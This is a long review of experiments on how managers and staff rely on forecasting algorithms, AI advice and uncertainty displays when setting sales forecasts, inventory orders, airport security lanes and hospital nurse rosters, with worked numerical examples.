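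Σ|model − final| / Σ|model − actual|.

Relative error is the average error of the signed-off forecast divided by that of the model's forecast, so a value above 1 means the changes made the forecast worse. If the model predicts 70 sales and the actual number is 80, raising the forecast to 75 gives an adjustment volume of 0.5 and a relative error of 0.5. Lowering it to 65 gives the same adjustment volume but a relative error of 1.5.

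| Average result | Opaque | Transparent | Adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 75 | 77 | 78 |
| Forecasts changed | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Adjustment volume (standard deviation) | 0.38 (0.47) | 0.25 (0.34) | 0.32 (0.64) |
| Relative error (standard deviation) | 1.07 (0.36) | 1.05 (0.22) | 1.08 (0.44) |
| "I understand how the sales model creates its forecasts" | 4.44 | 4.57 | 3.70 |
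| "I could bring my intuition into the forecasts" | 5.21 | 4.57 | 4.23 |
| "I am satisfied with my signed-off forecasts" | 5.24 | 4.46 | 4.16 |

People's changes made the forecasts 5% to 8% less accurate on average, whichever interface they used. Error did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.54). Transparency significantly reduced how much people changed the forecasts, and the results varied least in the transparent group, which had fewer very bad forecasts.

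Transparency probably limited the damage because it led people to make smaller changes, and most changes made the forecasts worse. Participants had no information beyond the sales history, which the model had already used. A person who knows that Mondays are slow might lower an opaque forecast of 70, but the transparent interface shows that Prophet has already subtracted 16.5 for Monday. Feddersen did not test whether people reasoned this way. Participants using the opaque interface may also have changed more forecasts because they had little else to do.

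The adjustable interface did worst because a small movement of the mouse could change many days at once. Dragging one day's value up by 10 adds 10 sales to the 14-day total. Raising Monday's effect by 10 changes two days, and raising the level by 10 changes all 14, adding 140 sales. People in this group left 38% of forecasts unchanged, but the changes they did make were the largest on average and varied the most. Four of the five largest adjustments in the experiment came from four people in this group, who made them almost entirely by altering components.

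Users were nonetheless most satisfied with the opaque version, because it was easy to operate and they felt they could use their intuition. Participants in the other two groups more often mentioned difficulty or confusion, and many asked for more time, experience or explanation. Participants rated the interface before they learned how accurate their forecasts were, so the ratings reflect how it felt to use, not how well it worked. A hospital or airport that chose software based on which version staff liked could easily choose the one that encourages the most unnecessary changes.

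On average, users of the transparent interface rated their own understanding slightly higher than users of the opaque one did. This doesn't quite fit Feddersen's suggestion that users of the opaque version knew the least but thought they understood the most. Only the adjustable group rated its understanding significantly lower, perhaps because the extra controls made people aware of how much they didn't know.

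Two features of the experiment make the comparison less certain. Participants earned a bonus of 20 cents for each percentage point by which they reduced the model's error, up to $1 per product, with no penalty for increasing it, so they risked nothing by changing a forecast. The opaque task also took less time for the same pay, and it filled up much faster than the others. Feddersen suspects that experienced online workers chose it and changed more forecasts because they had noticed that doing so carried no risk. This difference between the groups could explain some of the apparent effect of transparency.

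Human changes did help with one product, for which the model's forecast was visibly too low. More generally, people improved forecasts on average only where Prophet was less accurate than simple exponential smoothing, a basic method that gives more weight to recent sales. Prophet can automatically make this comparison on past data and flag the forecasts that do worse, which would direct people's attention to the cases where they are most likely to help.

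Feddersen originally planned to give participants useful information that the model lacked. In a pilot version, Monday sales had recently risen by 30% and Tuesday sales had fallen by 20%, but the model's forecast did not yet reflect these changes. Participants heard that there had been changes on those days and had to correct the forecast. For another product, they received bad advice from an imaginary colleague. Some of the ten people who tried the pilot found it overwhelming, so Feddersen removed both features. The final experiment therefore shows how transparency affects people who have no private information, which is a supervisor's strongest reason to override a forecast.

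### Averaging when a manager knows more

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied people who sometimes did know something the model didn't. They expected people to use naive advice weighting, which means taking the same weighted average of their own estimate and the model's every time:

final estimate = *w* × own estimate + (1 − *w*) × model's estimate.

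The weight *w* stays constant whether or not the person has useful private information.

Suppose a manager averages the model's forecast with their own, giving each a weight of 0.5. In an ordinary hour, the model predicts 400 passengers, the manager expects 460, and 400 arrive. The average is 430, which is 30 too high. In another hour, the manager knows about a diverted flight. The model still predicts 400, the manager expects 540, and 550 arrive. The average is 470, which is 80 too low. The manager under-relied on the model in the first hour and over-relied on it in the second, although the weight was the same.

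A different constant weight would not solve the problem. If one hour in 20 has a diverted flight, the mean error is 57.5 passengers using only the manager's estimates, 7.5 using only the model's, and 32.5 averaging the two with equal weights. Following the manager when there is a diverted flight and the model otherwise reduces the mean error to 0.5. With these numbers, using only the model's estimates is better than any constant average unless diverted flights affect more than 30% of hours. However, the model's single error of 150 passengers could still cause more trouble than several errors of 30.

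In Balakrishnan and colleagues' first experiment, participants saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. The experiment confirmed the tendency towards naive advice weighting, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants which inputs the algorithm considered. This feature transparency reduced prediction error by 25%, even though the algorithm remained a black box.

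A list of inputs helps because it shows people which of the things they know are already in the forecast. A supervisor who sees that a forecast uses the flight schedule, the weekday and the school calendar has no reason to add passengers for a school holiday. Information that isn't among the inputs, such as a broken train line to the airport, may justify an override. The supervisor can make this distinction without knowing how the model combines its inputs. The list would also be much easier to add to a small staffing screen than Feddersen's graphs.

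The third experiment encouraged people to use only their private information, instead of averaging, when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm. This reduced error by 34%. In the example, the manager would add the 150 passengers on the diverted flight to the model's 400, for a forecast of 550. In an ordinary hour, the manager would add nothing. The 34% and 25% come from separate experiments, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much better one method is than the other.

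*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, by Ibrahim and co-authors, gives a mathematical reason for asking people for adjustments. When a person makes a complete forecast, it mixes useful information with random errors in judging the ordinary crowd. In the example, the manager's estimate of 460 includes an error of 60 about passengers whom the model had predicted correctly. If the software asks only about the diverted flight and the manager guesses 120 instead of 150, the final forecast is 520 and the error is 30.

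Software can also correct managers' forecasts. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes a method by Flicker that removes biases from managers' forecasts and then converts the forecasts into demand distributions. In eight inventory experiments, some of which used images or sounds as the private information, the method did better than both the managers' own orders and the algorithms used for comparison.

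These methods work only if people can recognise useful private information. In an experiment by Goodwin and colleagues that Feddersen describes, participants kept acting on rumours that were right 62.5% of the time and gave only the direction of a change. In another, by Lim and O'Connor, people forecast soft-drink sales at Bondi Beach using temperature data. They noticed whether temperature was a good or poor guide to sales but used it suboptimally, and they gave it no more weight as the experiment went on. Practice alone may not teach a supervisor how much weight to give a piece of news. Asking for a reason may help, since Goodwin found that making people give a reason for a change to a forecast, or request the change explicitly, reduced harmful changes and kept useful ones.

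### When an explanation makes a model look too simple

Explaining how a model works can also discourage people from using it. According to Feddersen, *The risk of algorithm transparency* (2022), by Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, found that people may distrust an algorithm and stop using it if it seems too simple once they understand it. A supervisor might accept a forecast of 750 passengers until the screen shows that it is the average of the last four Mondays. The explanation doesn't make the forecast less accurate, and an average of recent Mondays may be hard to improve on.

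Feature transparency may largely avoid this risk because it lists the inputs without showing how simple the calculation is. Heathrow's explanation of its transfer forecasts went further by showing a simplified tree, and managers who mistook the tree for the real model could have underestimated the model. A sentence explaining that the real model makes finer distinctions would guard against that.

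In some settings, transparency has little effect either way. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, with 744 workers and 754 managers, in which explaining the algorithm hardly changed people's preferences. Telling managers how well they had performed increased the share who delegated the decision to the algorithm from 34% to 50%. Many managers had been overconfident about their own judgement, and explaining the algorithm did not correct this. A staffing system could give similar feedback by showing supervisors how their past overrides turned out.

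The same overview describes an experiment by Greiner and colleagues in which people estimated Airbnb prices. Participants relied more on an algorithm when they were told that it incorporated human expertise, especially if they received fixed pay. Telling staff this about a forecast might help them accept a good one, but it would not help them notice a diverted flight that the forecast leaves out.

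### A language model between the algorithm and the person

A large language model is an AI system that reads and writes ordinary text, so it can give its reasons in sentences. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) puts one between an inventory algorithm and the person placing the orders. The algorithm estimates demand from past sales and calculates how much stock to order, balancing shortage against surplus as the newsvendor rule does. The language model also reads product descriptions and dates, and can override the algorithm.

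They first tested the combination without people, on 1,320 inventory problems. The algorithm scored 0.445 on normalised profit. Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494 alone and 0.538 when it worked from the algorithm's recommendation. The language model was good at spotting sudden shifts in demand, lost deliveries and seasonal products such as swimwear. It sometimes treated random variation as a real shift, and was less reliable at tracking stock already on order.

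In a classroom experiment, 69 participants each played three inventory games based on real data, with a different arrangement each time. They scored 0.466 on average when they received an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, and 0.534 when they received a language model's recommendation and read its reasoning. In the remaining arrangement, the language model placed the orders and participants could only give it general guidance every four periods. The score was 0.464.

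Without any human involvement, the algorithm scored 0.376 in these games and the language model with the algorithm scored 0.482. People therefore added 0.090 to the algorithm's score and 0.052 to the combined system's. The combined system's initial lead of 0.106 was larger than the 0.068 difference between the two groups of human decisions, so the written reasoning may have contributed nothing. To find out, researchers would have to give some participants the language model's recommendation without its reasons.

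Participants helped when the language model reasoned incorrectly about the situation, for example when it failed to account for an order that would never arrive. Dublin Airport's missing officers were a similar failure of supply. Participants did less well when they could only give guidance, scoring 0.464, slightly below the same system working alone. This is a reason to be cautious about having a manager write general instructions in the morning and then letting software assign staff all day.

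A written explanation can also lead people to over-rely on a forecast. If a language model misidentifies random variation as a surge, it can still generate a plausible reason, such as a school holiday. Newer models may make this mistake less often, and people may also have less to add to their forecasts.

### Whether the combination beats the better of the two

A 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI frequently fail to outperform the better of the person and the AI alone. Baek and colleagues cite it and present their own result as an exception. The standard is demanding because a person can forecast much better with AI and still not meet it. The manager who averaged forecasts had a mean error of 32.5 passengers, compared with 57.5 from personal judgement alone, but the model alone had an error of 7.5, so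 the airport would have had better forecasts without the manager's changes.

The comparison is harder for an individual because nobody can play the same game for the first time both with and without AI. Baek and colleagues compared the spread of scores among people who had AI help with the spread among those who didn't. From this, they calculated the minimum share of participants who must have done better with AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. It was between 30% and 60%, depending on the game. The improvement in the average therefore didn't come only from weak players copying good advice.

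In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information and to a lesser extent because they underestimated the AI. This fits the hiring experiment, in which feedback on managers' own performance worked but transparency did not. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the cases in which it was confident, and people decided the uncertain ones after seeing its prediction. Showing people the predictions added negligible benefit beyond automating the confident cases.

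At an airport where each lane screens 150 passengers an hour, a similar system could open four lanes automatically when the predicted range is 470 to 580 passengers, because every number in that range requires four. It would refer a range of 540 to 680 to the supervisor, since that could require either four or five. But if the model has no data about a diverted flight, its predicted range can be narrow and still wrong. The supervisor would need a way to interrupt the automatic decision, and would have to be watching closely enough to use it.

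*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically when AI assistance improves or impairs the decisions of a person with private information. The effect depends partly on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows. The paper also examines correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping sources of information as independent. If a supervisor expects a crowd because of a football match, and the model predicts one because of the same match, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A supervisor who forgets this may become too certain and call in extra staff. Feature transparency could reveal the overlap by showing that the model already uses the fixture list.

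### From forecast errors to staff numbers

In most of these experiments, the participant's final answer was a prediction. A supervisor has to convert the prediction into a whole number of lanes, which can reverse the ranking of good and bad forecasts. If a lane screens 150 passengers an hour, the manager who averages forecasts opens the right number of lanes in both of the earlier examples. In the ordinary hour, the averaged forecast is 430 passengers and the actual number is 400, and both require three lanes. In the hour with the diverted flight, the averaged forecast is 470 and the actual number is 550, and both require four. A manager who followed the model's forecast of 400 would open three lanes in that hour and leave 100 people waiting. If each lane screened only 100 passengers an hour, the manager who averages would open one lane too many in the ordinary hour and one too few in the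 other.

Feddersen's bonus and those of Dietvorst and colleagues also treated overestimates and underestimates alike, so participants had no reason to prefer either. In a hospital or at a checkpoint, a staff shortage may do more harm than a surplus, so habitually raising the forecast can be sensible if the software hasn't already added a margin. A list of the software's inputs wouldn't show whether it had added one.

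Participants also could not change past exam results or sales, and they faced no complaints from reassigned colleagues or passengers who missed flights. Experienced staff may behave differently too. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people with more expertise in the subject relied less on a formula and performed worse. A checkpoint supervisor might therefore override forecasts more often than a student would, though usually with better private information than an experiment provides. Tests of explanations with ward managers, and of explained and unexplained algorithms in a working firm, come closer to real staffing conditions.

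The inventory game is the closest of these tasks to staffing because players make a series of decisions in which shortages and surpluses have different costs. But in the game, unsold stock carries over to the next period, and customers who find an empty shelf are lost. At a checkpoint, a crew's idle time can't be used later, and passengers who don't get through stay in the queue. An airport that opens one lane too few at seven o'clock can therefore still have a long queue at eight, even if the forecast and staffing for eight are both right.

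## Laboratory experiments on workload and time pressure

The participants in those experiments did not have a queue growing while they decided. A supervisor often wants a queue forecast because the queue is already growing, and may follow the forecast without checking it or have no time to look at it.

### Recommending jokes to a line of customers

Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, studied this with a simulated service desk. Roughly 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*. They recommended jokes to simulated customers, who arrived at random and lined up on the screen. Participants saw how each customer had rated four jokes, on a scale from −10 to 10, and chose which of eight others the customer might enjoy.

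The session had five rounds of five minutes. At high load, a customer arrived every eight seconds on average. Participants earned more if the customer liked the joke and if the customer received it soon after joining the line. They earned nothing for customers still waiting when the round ended.

Some participants worked without an algorithm, while others had either a better or a worse one. Participants knew that the algorithm used the same four ratings they saw, but they got no reasons for any particular recommendation. The instructions that Snyder and colleagues published for the busy version with the better algorithm compared it to a tool that polls hundreds of people about jokes. One button revealed the algorithm's choice and selected it, and a second click submitted it.

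People were more willing to follow the advice when the algorithm was better and when the load was high. Those with the better algorithm recommended better jokes than people with no algorithm. Those with the worse algorithm did slightly worse than people with no algorithm, so some of them must have followed advice they should have ignored.

The algorithm improved speed much less. Customers got through faster with an algorithm than without one only when the load was high and participants had the better algorithm, although participants in every group would have gained by working faster. In the high-load group with the better algorithm, participants who used the advice also submitted it more quickly, especially in later rounds, when they increasingly defaulted to the algorithm's choice.

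### Accepting advice and acting on it quickly

A person who receives a recommendation decides whether to follow it and how long to think first. One participant choosing a joke for a customer might submit the algorithm's choice immediately. Another might study the ratings and pick a joke before looking at the algorithm's choice and switching to it. A log would record the same adherence for both, but the second participant's customers wait longer.

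Small differences in thinking time matter a great deal when a server is busy. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, base their analysis on a standard formula for one server and random arrivals. If customers arrive at a rate *λ* and each takes a time *T* to serve, the average wait before service is

*W* = *λE*[*T*²] / (2(1 − *λE*[*T*])),

where *E* denotes an average. Suppose a customer arrives every eight seconds on average and each takes exactly seven seconds to serve. The average wait is 24.5 seconds. If a good algorithm cuts the service time to six seconds, the wait falls to 9 seconds. If looking at the algorithm's choice adds half a second instead, the wait rises to about 56 seconds. Above eight seconds, the line keeps growing. These are long-run averages that a five-minute round would not reach, but they show how an accurate algorithm can fail to shorten a queue, or even lengthen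 it, when people consult it on top of doing their own thinking.

Boyaci, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2020), in *Human and machine*, show mathematically that accurate advice can also make people think harder when they are under time pressure or doing several things at once. For example, a supervisor who expects a quiet hour might stop to work out why the forecast shows a crowd. In the joke experiment, however, participants with the better algorithm and a high load thought less as the session went on.

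Mistakes in AI advice can lengthen a queue even when the advice shortens the average task. Suppose a manager receives a staffing request every ten minutes on average and takes six minutes to settle each one. Under the queueing formula, the average wait is 4.5 minutes. With AI advice, the manager needs only two minutes per request, but one decision in ten is wrong and takes another 30 minutes to correct. The average time spent on a request falls to five minutes, yet the average wait rises to 10.6 minutes because other requests must wait during the long corrections. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. Their model covers any AI output that people have to check, but they did not test it on staffing.

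Delay has different consequences for someone who assigns staff. Suppose arrivals at a checkpoint rise at eight o'clock from 600 to 750 passengers an hour, and the software immediately recommends a fifth lane. The supervisor agrees but watches the cameras for 20 minutes before opening it. Four lanes can screen 600 passengers an hour, so by 8:20 a queue of 50 has formed. Five lanes can screen 750, which only matches the new arrivals, so until arrivals drop, the queue stays at 50 and each passenger waits four minutes. The record would still show that the supervisor followed the recommendation.

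### Checking less under pressure

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, checking AI output less is rational when work piles up, because each minute of checking delays every other task in the queue. A manager with one request might examine any recommendation with at least a 5% chance of being wrong, but with ten requests waiting might examine only those with at least a 20% chance. More errors then get through when there is the least capacity to fix them.

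Experiments partly support the idea that people rely more on AI advice under time pressure. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) tested AI advice in pathology. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the advice averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, and each average covers 280 estimates. People's confidence in their answers hardly changed, so a rushed supervisor may not notice that they are relying more on the forecast.

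*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) also found that people under time pressure relied more on AI advice, were worse at telling when to use it, and were slightly less accurate. Participants who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but they also used it less well. This is discouraging for airports, where the stakes are high because a bad decision can make people miss flights.

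The evidence is mixed. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found no significant increase in over-reliance under time pressure when people saw the AI's advice before making their own decision (p = 0.13). People were faster when they saw the advice first than when they saw it afterwards, with or without time pressure. The comparison was flawed because people who had worked under pressure kept hurrying once it ended. The second experiment therefore had each participant work under only one condition. If supervisors also keep hurrying after a rush, they may check the forecasts too little when work slows down.

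Workers seem to speed up briefly when they see a queue grow, rather than staying faster. In *What's in a Queue?* (Kagan, 2026), online workers filled virtual grocery orders that arrived over time. Just after a new order arrived, they worked about 20% faster and, if they could choose, were more than twice as likely to pick an easy order. Another group, which couldn't see the queue or the arrival alerts, had essentially the same overall speed and error rate, apparently because workers who could see the queue slowed down in quiet periods. A duty manager has to see the queue to decide where staff should go, so hiding it isn't an option. The tendency to pick easy jobs could still matter if a manager moves an officer to the next lane and puts off a harder decision about another terminal.

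### Teaching people what the algorithm is good for

An earlier working paper from the same project, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), also tested ways to encourage people to use the algorithm's advice. Snyder and colleagues designed the experiment with ReUp Education, a company whose coaches use algorithms in their work with students. Relying on the algorithm improved performance, but participants generally relied on it very little, in line with research on algorithm aversion. Higher customer loads increased reliance, and the effect grew over time because busy participants had more chances to see how the algorithm performed.

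The learning interventions increased reliance, and the most effective were abstract descriptions of the algorithm's benefits. For a security forecast, a comparable message might be "this forecast has been closer than the duty manager's estimate in four hours out of five". Staff can read this in seconds before the shift, when nobody is waiting. The message would be harmful if the forecast were poor, because it encourages staff to follow the forecast without helping them recognise when it is wrong. Unlike feature transparency, it also doesn't show them which information the model already uses.

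Participants also learned from experience, which the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* calls "learning by using". Such learning would take longer in an airport terminal. At 7.5 arrivals a minute, about 190 customers arrive in 25 minutes, and a fast participant could serve most of them. Heathrow's system makes a new forecast every 15 minutes, so a manager sees 32 in an eight-hour shift and needs about six shifts to see 190.

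### McDonald's managers adjusting a shift

In *Real-time schedule adjustment decisions*, Hur, Mabert and Bretthauer (2004) tested the staffing decision itself. They gave managers from a McDonald's franchise scenarios and asked how they would change the day's work schedule, as managers must when demand differs from the plan or workers don't turn up. The researchers judged the decisions mainly by profitability. The study predates machine-learning staffing tools and examined how managers change a schedule, so it provides no evidence about reliance on AI.

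Senior managers at a store with a higher proportion of part-time staff made more changes than junior managers and earned slightly higher profits, provided that all employees accepted their new hours. Managers at a store with more part-timers also did slightly better overall, particularly when they were short of staff, perhaps because part-timers had more hours to spare.

For anyone designing a forecast display, the more useful finding is that managers could get most of the benefit of adjusting a schedule by knowing only whether demand would be higher or lower than planned. Suppose a checkpoint has four lanes open, enough for 600 passengers an hour, and 780 arrive. A supervisor who knows only that the hour will be busier might open a fifth lane, which covers 150 of the extra 180 passengers. One who wrongly expects a quiet hour and closes a lane increases the shortfall from 180 to 330. When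 time is short, checking that a forecast has the direction right may therefore be more valuable than refining the number.

In a companion study, *Real-time work schedule adjustment decisions* (2004), Hur and colleagues compared experienced managers with heuristics, which are computer rules that find good schedules but don't guarantee the best one. The heuristics increased profits more than the managers did. More extensive changes generally earned more, although each further change added less. A manager under pressure could therefore make only the few most valuable changes.

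Profit in these studies depends partly on employees accepting the changes and working as well as before. *Call to Duty*, by Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou, analysed 1.5 million transactions from 25 real restaurants in 2016, according to INFORMS's *New Research Shows Unpredictable Work Schedules Impact Restaurant Revenue*. When managers asked servers without notice to stay past the end of their shift, the average bill at their tables fell by 4.4%. It did not fall when servers had a couple of days' notice. The servers may have put less effort into selling extra dishes, a task with no direct equivalent at a security lane. However, some warehouse managers also object to rapid reassignment.

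### From jokes to security lanes

Participants in the joke experiment served the customers themselves, so the line stood still while they thought, whereas security lanes keep running while a duty manager thinks. In the fifth-lane example, a minute's hesitation adds two or three people to the queue, which matters little if the alternative is sending a crew to another Heathrow terminal, which takes more than half an hour. The experiment's results on speed therefore apply more directly to people who serve customers than to people who assign staff.

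The greater willingness to follow advice under load is more likely to carry over, since two of the three time-pressure experiments had results in the same direction. But it may do more harm in a terminal than in the experiment, where a fast stream of customers did not make the algorithm less accurate. At a checkpoint that sets its staffing from a forecast, a long queue often means the forecast was too low. If, for example, the forecast is badly wrong in 10% of hours, and long queues form in 80% of those hours but only 5% of the others, then the forecast is badly wrong in 64% of the hours with a long queue. A manager who follows the forecast more closely under pressure would be doing so when it is most likely to be wrong, unless newer data have already corrected it.

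The joke algorithm also had the same ratings as the participants, so they lost little by defaulting to the better version. A duty manager who has heard about a diverted flight could lose a good deal by defaulting to a forecast that doesn't account for it. Mistakes in the experiment had minor consequences, because a bad joke affected one customer and participants made a new decision for the next. Lending a crew to another terminal can leave the first one short for an hour.

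An airport could decide before the rush which recommendations staff should act on at once. Opening a lane with officers who are already nearby is easy to reverse, so a supervisor could do it immediately unless they have information the system lacks. Before transferring officers between terminals, the supervisor should check the latest flight information, even if a queue is building. None of these experiments tested such a rule.

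## User studies and interviews with hospital planners

Ward managers have more time to study a forecast than a duty manager with a growing queue. Most hospital wards draw up a monthly shift plan four to ten weeks ahead, and managers often rely on experience and current patient numbers. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a forecasting tool with 16 staff at a hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who write these plans, and four were registered nurses, who work to them. The test schedules were for a fictional ward, but the task was close to the managers' normal work.

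### Three versions of a ward forecast

The tool forecast how much care patients would need on each shift over the next 30 days, and how many staff would be unexpectedly absent, for example through illness. It measured care in minutes, using a German scale that rates each patient's daily needs, and divided the total by the 480 minutes in a shift to get the number of nurses needed. A forecast of 3,360 minutes meant 7 nurses. An overview marked the days and shifts on which the planned staffing looked too high or too low.

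Each participant used three versions of the forecast display. The simplest showed the forecast as a single line. Another added a lighter band for the 95% prediction interval, with an information button explaining that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. The most detailed version kept the band and added a chart comparing some of the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. Participants saw the two simpler versions in varying order and the most detailed one last.

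With each version, participants looked at the late shifts from 10 to 20 March. They named the days that needed action, the days with the lowest care demand and the days with the most absences. When the version showed a band, they also named the days on which the care forecast was most certain and the absence forecast least certain.

Rollwagen and colleagues scored the answers with F1, a measure that penalises both wrong answers and missed ones. Precision is the share of the days a person named that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct days that the person named. The score is

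F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the correct days are the 12th and the 17th, and a manager names the 12th, 14th and 15th, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2. F1 is 0.4, compared with 1 for a perfect answer.

| Average F1 score | Line only | Line and band | Line, band and past accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days needing action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lowest care demand | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
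| Most absences | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Most certain care forecast | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Least certain absence forecast | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The managers were almost perfect at identifying the days that needed action, but the overview had already marked those days. Their high scores show only that they could find the software's warnings. We can't tell from the scores whether they would have noticed the same shortages by comparing the forecast with the schedule themselves.

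### Reading the band's height instead of its width

Participants were much worse at reading uncertainty. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band when they should have compared its width from day to day. If the band runs from 9 to 11 nurses on Tuesday and from 4 to 9 on Thursday, Thursday's forecast is less certain. But a manager who wanted a reserve nurse on the less certain day and looked for the highest point would schedule the nurse for Tuesday. Participants kept making these mistakes even after reading the note behind the information button.

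The chart of past accuracy may have helped a little. Average recall in identifying the day with the least certain absence forecast rose from 0.44 to 0.75, the only significant difference in the reading scores. If there was one correct day, 12 of the 16 people named it, up from 7. But they had also practiced more by then, and their average score on the other uncertainty question fell.

People misread intervals in other ways too. Leffrang and Müller's *Should I Follow this Model?* describes earlier research in which people took the ends of a temperature interval for the day's high and low, or assumed that every value inside an interval was equally likely. A ward manager who made the first mistake with a range of 4 to 9 nurses might think the shift would need 4 nurses at its quietest and 9 at its busiest.

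In one experiment, 79 students predicted how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy over the next three weeks, then saw a model's forecast and could revise their own. Adding a 95% band to the forecast made no significant difference to how closely they followed the model. Students followed the model less when the display showed 20 possible future lines instead, even though the model's median error was 10.9 beds, compared with 17.7 for their first forecasts. Showing uncertainty vividly can therefore lead people to rely too little on a forecast that is better than their own.

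Leffrang and Müller (2025), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Time Series Forecasts*, repeated the comparison with 239 people, and the results favoured the band. The ward managers' difficulties don't necessarily contradict this. A person can make better use of a forecast without being able to say which day is least certain. Also, the students in the earlier experiment had already encountered confidence intervals in statistics courses.

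Forecasting specialists tend to worry that users will ignore uncertainty. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 specialists for *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, a paper about the harm forecasts can do. One had seen people ignore the range around the predicted value. Another said that a single figure makes a forecast seem less risky than it is. The paper recommends communicating uncertainty clearly and giving a range of outcomes. But many of the ward managers paid attention to the range and still drew the wrong conclusion from it, so adding a range to the chart is not enough to make users understand the uncertainty.

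Some managers also didn't know what to do with the information. One saw little use in being shown a program's uncertainty, but said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan extra staff. The newsvendor rule can turn an interval into advice on how many extra staff to plan. Suppose the forecast is seven nurses on both Tuesday and Thursday, with a 95% range of 6 to 8 on Tuesday and 4 to 10 on Thursday. If need follows a normal distribution and a missing nurse costs three times as much as a spare one, the best staffing levels are about 7.3 and 8.0. The manager would then roster seven nurses on Tuesday and eight on Thursday.

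The software could display "Thursday is hard to predict. Plan one extra nurse." Rollwagen and colleagues recommend written warnings and suggested actions like this, along with colour-coded risk levels and worked examples, but have not tested any of them. The message would also have to show whether the recommended staffing already included the extra nurse, so that managers don't add a second one.

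### Whether managers should have been less confident

Participants rated their confidence in their decisions on a seven-point scale after using each version. Average confidence was 5.00 with the line alone and 3.94 when the band appeared, a significant drop (p = 0.006). It was 4.44 with the chart of past accuracy, which did not differ significantly from either other average.

A designer might see the drop as a fault, because participants read the basic forecast about as well with the band as without it. Their average F1 score on the three questions common to all versions was 0.81 with the line alone, 0.79 with the band and 0.80 with the past-accuracy chart. Those questions asked only what the forecast showed, such as which day had the highest predicted absences. The answer is the same however uncertain the prediction is, so participants had no reason to become less sure of it.

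But a manager choosing a staffing level should sometimes be less sure. If Thursday could require anything from four to nine nurses, seven may not be enough, and a manager who sees only the number seven may be too confident. Ideally, a manager's confidence would fall only on days with a wide range. Participants gave one rating for each version, so nobody knows whether their confidence followed this pattern. Those who misread the width of the range could not have adjusted their confidence reliably.

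The extra questions may also have lowered confidence. Participants answered the two difficult questions about uncertainty only when the band was visible, and they rated their confidence afterwards. Someone who has just struggled to find the least certain day may feel less confident about everything else. The comparison would be fairer if participants rated their confidence before answering those questions.

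The researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the tasks, so the intervals can't show how confident people should have been. In a test with real forecasts, managers could choose a staffing level and rate their confidence for each day, and researchers could compare both with the staff the ward turned out to need. Lower confidence would be useful if managers also kept more staff in reserve on the days when forecasts were most often wrong.

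### Suggestions with and without reasons

The tool also suggested changes to a schedule for 22 fictional nurses. This part used fixed rules. The software added penalty points when a schedule had too many or too few staff, or broke a rule such as the limit of five working days in a row. It then looked for changes to single shifts that would reduce the penalty. For example, it suggested giving a nurse called Heinrich Ziegler the day off on 7 March.

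Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions without reasons and six with them, in varying order. The reasons were very short, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The 16 participants accepted 71 of 96 suggestions without reasons (an average of 4.44 each) and 72 of 96 with them (4.50 each). Confidence hardly changed either, at 5.69 without reasons and 5.75 with them.

In interviews, however, participants mostly liked the explanations. Eleven found them useful, and several said they made them more willing to act on the advice. Three had not noticed them. Like the satisfaction ratings in Feddersen's sales experiment, these comments are poor evidence of what people did.

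Eye-tracking glasses showed that with explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that people treated the reasons as reassurance and checked the schedule less. That is possible, but the added text also takes longer to read. The evidence for a change in seconds spent on each part was weaker than the evidence for a change in shares.

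Less checking would matter if it led people to accept bad suggestions. The study did not grade the suggestions as good or bad, so its results can't show whether this happened. An average of 4.5 acceptances could include over-reliance by one manager and under-reliance by another. The average could also stay the same even if people accepted different suggestions. An experiment that included some deliberately bad advice would show whether explanations help managers spot it.

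The reasons gave managers little to check. "Reduction of overstaffing" adds almost nothing to a suggestion that a nurse take a day off, whereas "ten nurses planned, seven needed" would let the manager compare the claim with the forecast and the schedule. The study also had only 16 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect, and better explanations might have a larger one.

Managers also had no private information about the fictional nurses. On their own wards, they might know that Heinrich had swapped shifts for a different day off, or that the colleague left on duty was new. One participant wanted a person to review every schedule because staff have many individual wishes. More confident participants accepted fewer suggestions, but the study doesn't show whether their refusals were wise. Acceptance rates on real wards could be quite different from 4.5 out of six suggestions.

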